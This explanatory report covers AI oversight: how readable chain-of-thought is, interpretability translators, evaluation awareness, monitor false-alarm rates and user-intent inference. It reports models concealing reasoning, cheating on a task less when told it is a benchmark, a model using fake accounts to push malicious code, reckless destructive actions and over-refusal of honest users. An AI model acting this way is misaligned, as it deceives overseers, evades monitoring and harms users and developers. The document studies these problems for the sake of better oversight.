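The chain of thought can reveal what an agent believes and what it plans to do before it acts. If the paying agent wrote that the bank's software couldn't send more than £1,000, that would suggest a misunderstanding, while writing that a manager would ask questions would suggest it was trying to avoid those questions. But a model can give a reason that had little influence on it, as Kimi K2.5 apparently did in the email experiments, or leave out the reason that mattered.

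How much of its reasoning a model can leave unwritten depends partly on how hard the task is. Most people can add 17 and 25 in their heads but need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and anyone who finds the paper can follow the working. Language models likewise need to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. As they get better at working things out internally, they write out reasoning that others can follow for fewer tasks.

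AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitors depend on were weakening in late 2026, and Taylor and colleagues add that some were weakening faster than AISI expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also better at keeping a topic out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to do so over very long stretches. Because the models were following explicit instructions, this result doesn't show how often they hide things unprompted. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

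Developers have found much the same. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Losing access to a model's reasoning matters most when its actions look ordinary. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, and the reasoning is also the main clue in the example of the six payments.

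Another source of evidence is the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to translate these numbers into text. The first describes the numbers in words, and the second tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out something important tends to earn less reward.

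Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A monitor that read only the model's words could not have found this directly.

However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. If the caller always said "green" for red, and the other person had learned to draw in red on hearing it, the drawings would be perfect but anyone listening in would be misled about the colour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their examples with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Even an accurate description may concern information that the model isn't using, a problem that also affected the probes in the maze study.

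Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools like these, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also require access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model usually doesn't have.

Internal activity may be most useful for judging whether an agent knew what it was doing. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. That awareness doesn't imply a hidden goal. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic said it was "fairly confident" that the worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, came from trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means.

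### When the agent recognises the test

Developers test models before release partly to predict how the models will behave afterwards. These predictions are much less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent always behaves well and a 10% chance that it behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. The second kind would misbehave in 20% of situations it thinks are real. If the agent passes 20 tests without recognising any of them, the probability that it is the second kind falls from 10% to about 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the probability stays at 10% however many tests it passes, because both kinds of agent would pass. If it recognises 95% of tests, the overseer needs about 440 tests to learn as much as from 20 unrecognised ones.

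凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-deployment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test, or whether it behaved differently as a result. A model that wonders about tests as often during real work might behave the same in both settings, so the overseer also needs to know how often the model wonders about tests in real use.

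Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The 29% and 96% figures measure different things and come from different tests, so they don't show a rise.

A third figure is more closely tied to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts and a judge model scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools had connected the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. Of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, 43% scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little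 about the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. Overseers want evaluation invariance, which means that the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test, and a model could have this property even if it were highly aware of tests.

The direct way to check is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task on which Claude models tended to cheat, adding one line to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

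| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Someone who compared the two models only with the extra line would conclude that Anthropic had nearly eliminated the cheating. Without the line, the improvement is real but much smaller. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. The line may also have reminded Fable 5.2 to behave, in which case the drop in cheating would partly reflect obedience.

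In an AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the same ambiguity arises, because either better training or knowing they were in a test could explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

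Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that pre-release tests are still necessary but that control should rely mainly on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. Real use at least includes the situations the overseer cares about, though an agent may suspect that someone is watching it there too.

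### Most alarms are false

Harmful runs are probably rare in real use, so even a monitor that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the runs it flags. Suppose an agent carries out a million runs, 100 of which have a harmful purpose, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The monitor flags 90 harmful runs and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

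This is Bayes' rule again, with a very low prior. A flag makes a harmful purpose about 90 times as likely, but that only raises the probability from 0.01% to about 0.9%. An overseer who shut down every flagged agent, or accused it of meaning harm, would nearly always be wrong.

Making the first monitor strict enough to solve this would be difficult. For half the flags to be right while still catching 90 harmful runs, it could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless run in 11,000. It is easier to add a second review. Here is what happens if the second reviewer is no more accurate than the first but makes independent mistakes:

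| Stage | Runs reviewed | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second monitor | 10,089 | 81 | 100 | 45% |

People could read the remaining 181 runs. The cost is that 19 harmful runs get through, compared with 10 after a single review.

The benefit of a second monitor depends on its mistakes being independent of the first's. If the first monitor flagged thousands of runs because they involved legitimate security work, a second monitor that read the same text might flag them all again. It helps if the second monitor uses different evidence, such as the agent's internal activity or the user's original request.

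Anthropic used a staged review to look for further incidents like the four break-ins. The first stage searched about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer reading. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first stage was looking for internet access, which is usually harmless, so the number of flags doesn't mean it worked badly, but a first-stage flag is little evidence of intent.

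The search also shows why companies should keep records. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group that also had internet access. The company found that group in August, including an incident from January. If Anthropic had kept only the transcripts that its first scan flagged, nobody could have found the incident.

Reviewers can re-examine an agent's behaviour using only transcripts, but to test an explanation by rerunning the agent, they also need the model. OpenAI had deactivated the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack.

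Anthropic's risk report distinguishes monitoring after the event from interventions that block an action. If every flag in the example above blocked an action, the monitor would interrupt 9,999 harmless runs. That may be acceptable for actions that can't be undone, like deleting the only copy of a database, because a second review would come too late. For most other work, it makes more sense to let the agent continue and review the record afterwards.

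### When the observed agent is a user

AI systems also infer the intent of the people who use them. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix almost certainly wants to avoid an accident, but a few people might want to cause harm. A system that refuses to answer avoids helping those few, but leaves the careful majority less safe.

How readily a system should refuse depends on how bad it would be to turn away an honest user or to help a harmful one. Suppose helping an honest user does 1 unit of good and helping a harmful one does 10 units of harm. The system should then refuse only when the chance of a harmful purpose is above about 9%. If helping a harmful user does 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. At a chance of 0.2%, the system would turn away 499 honest people for every harmful one. A refusal on the most dangerous subjects is therefore almost no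 evidence that the person who asked meant harm, and the system shouldn't treat them as a suspect.

Developers try to reduce both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Mythos* that the model is very good at refusing harmful requests without adding many unnecessary refusals. But even a better classifier can't distinguish between two people who send exactly the same message for different reasons without more evidence about them.

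Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists several places where evidence of a user's intent can be used: safeguards that operate while the model is answering, monitoring after launch, enforcement against accounts, and a trusted access programme. An account's history can reveal a pattern that no single question would. Trusted access can change the prior, since a request for help with a security flaw is more likely to be benign if it comes from a hospital's security team than from an anonymous account. Using either account history or trusted access requires the company to know more about its users.

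This reduces users' privacy, partly through tools built for another purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their translations of a model's internal activity included user traits that the model could infer from context, such as gender or occupation. A tool for monitoring the model may therefore also reveal things that users never stated. Replayable records also reduce privacy, because they usually contain whatever the user typed or uploaded. A company could limit this by restricting who can read the records and deleting routine ones after a fixed period, though it would then lack records of some incidents that come to light late.

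Users also need to know when a system has inferred their intent, so that they can correct it if it is wrong. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 respond to biology, cybersecurity and frontier AI development. Anthropic originally announced that, in a narrow set of cases involving frontier AI development, it would alter users' requests and steer the model without telling them. A researcher might have spent days trying to work out why the answers were poor. After strong protests, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours, and users now always see when a classifier has moved them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

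Users who can see what a system has inferred about their intent can object to it, but that doesn't establish whether the user or the system is right. Someone can falsely claim to be a nurse or a student, for example. An explanation is strong evidence only if it would be hard to fake, and asking for proof of identity or employment further reduces the user's privacy. For less dangerous subjects, the system could ask what the person is working on and accept a plausible answer.

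### Should overseers judge actions alone?

Given how uncertain these inferences are, overseers might do better to ignore intent. They could decide which actions an agent may take, block the rest and undo any damage. Deleting a database does the same damage whatever the agent intended. Rules about actions are also easier to check, and they still work if the agent's chain of thought is misleading or missing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures of AI development, including how well a company can oversee its agents' actions and intervene in them.

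AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. They disagreed about whether monitoring AI systems' actions, along with measures such as blocking or rolling back suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If so, developers can rely more on safeguards during use; otherwise, they need stronger evidence before release that the model itself has acceptable goals.

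The main argument for considering intent is that it helps predict what the agent will do next. Suppose the company blocks the paying agent from splitting bills. An agent that had misunderstood the limit will probably ask for approval next time. One that was trying to avoid the manager may look for another way to do so, such as recording the bill under a different department. Both agents acted the same way before the block, so an overseer who considers only actions has no reason to watch one more closely than the other.

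This argument is only as reliable as the inference behind it, and an agent could exploit a system that gave it credit for good intentions. An agent with a harmful goal has a reason to make its behaviour sound harmless, but an agent with a harmless goal has little reason to make its behaviour sound harmful, so signs of bad intent should usually count for more than signs of good intent. They still aren't proof, since alarming behaviour has often turned out to have an innocent explanation.

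It makes sense for rules about actions to determine what an agent may do now, and for overseers to use inferred intent to decide which runs to investigate, what to fix and how much access to give the agent next. Overseers shouldn't allow a forbidden action just because the explanation for it is reassuring. If the paying agent writes that the manager would surely agree to the £5,400 payment, the overseer can ask the manager.
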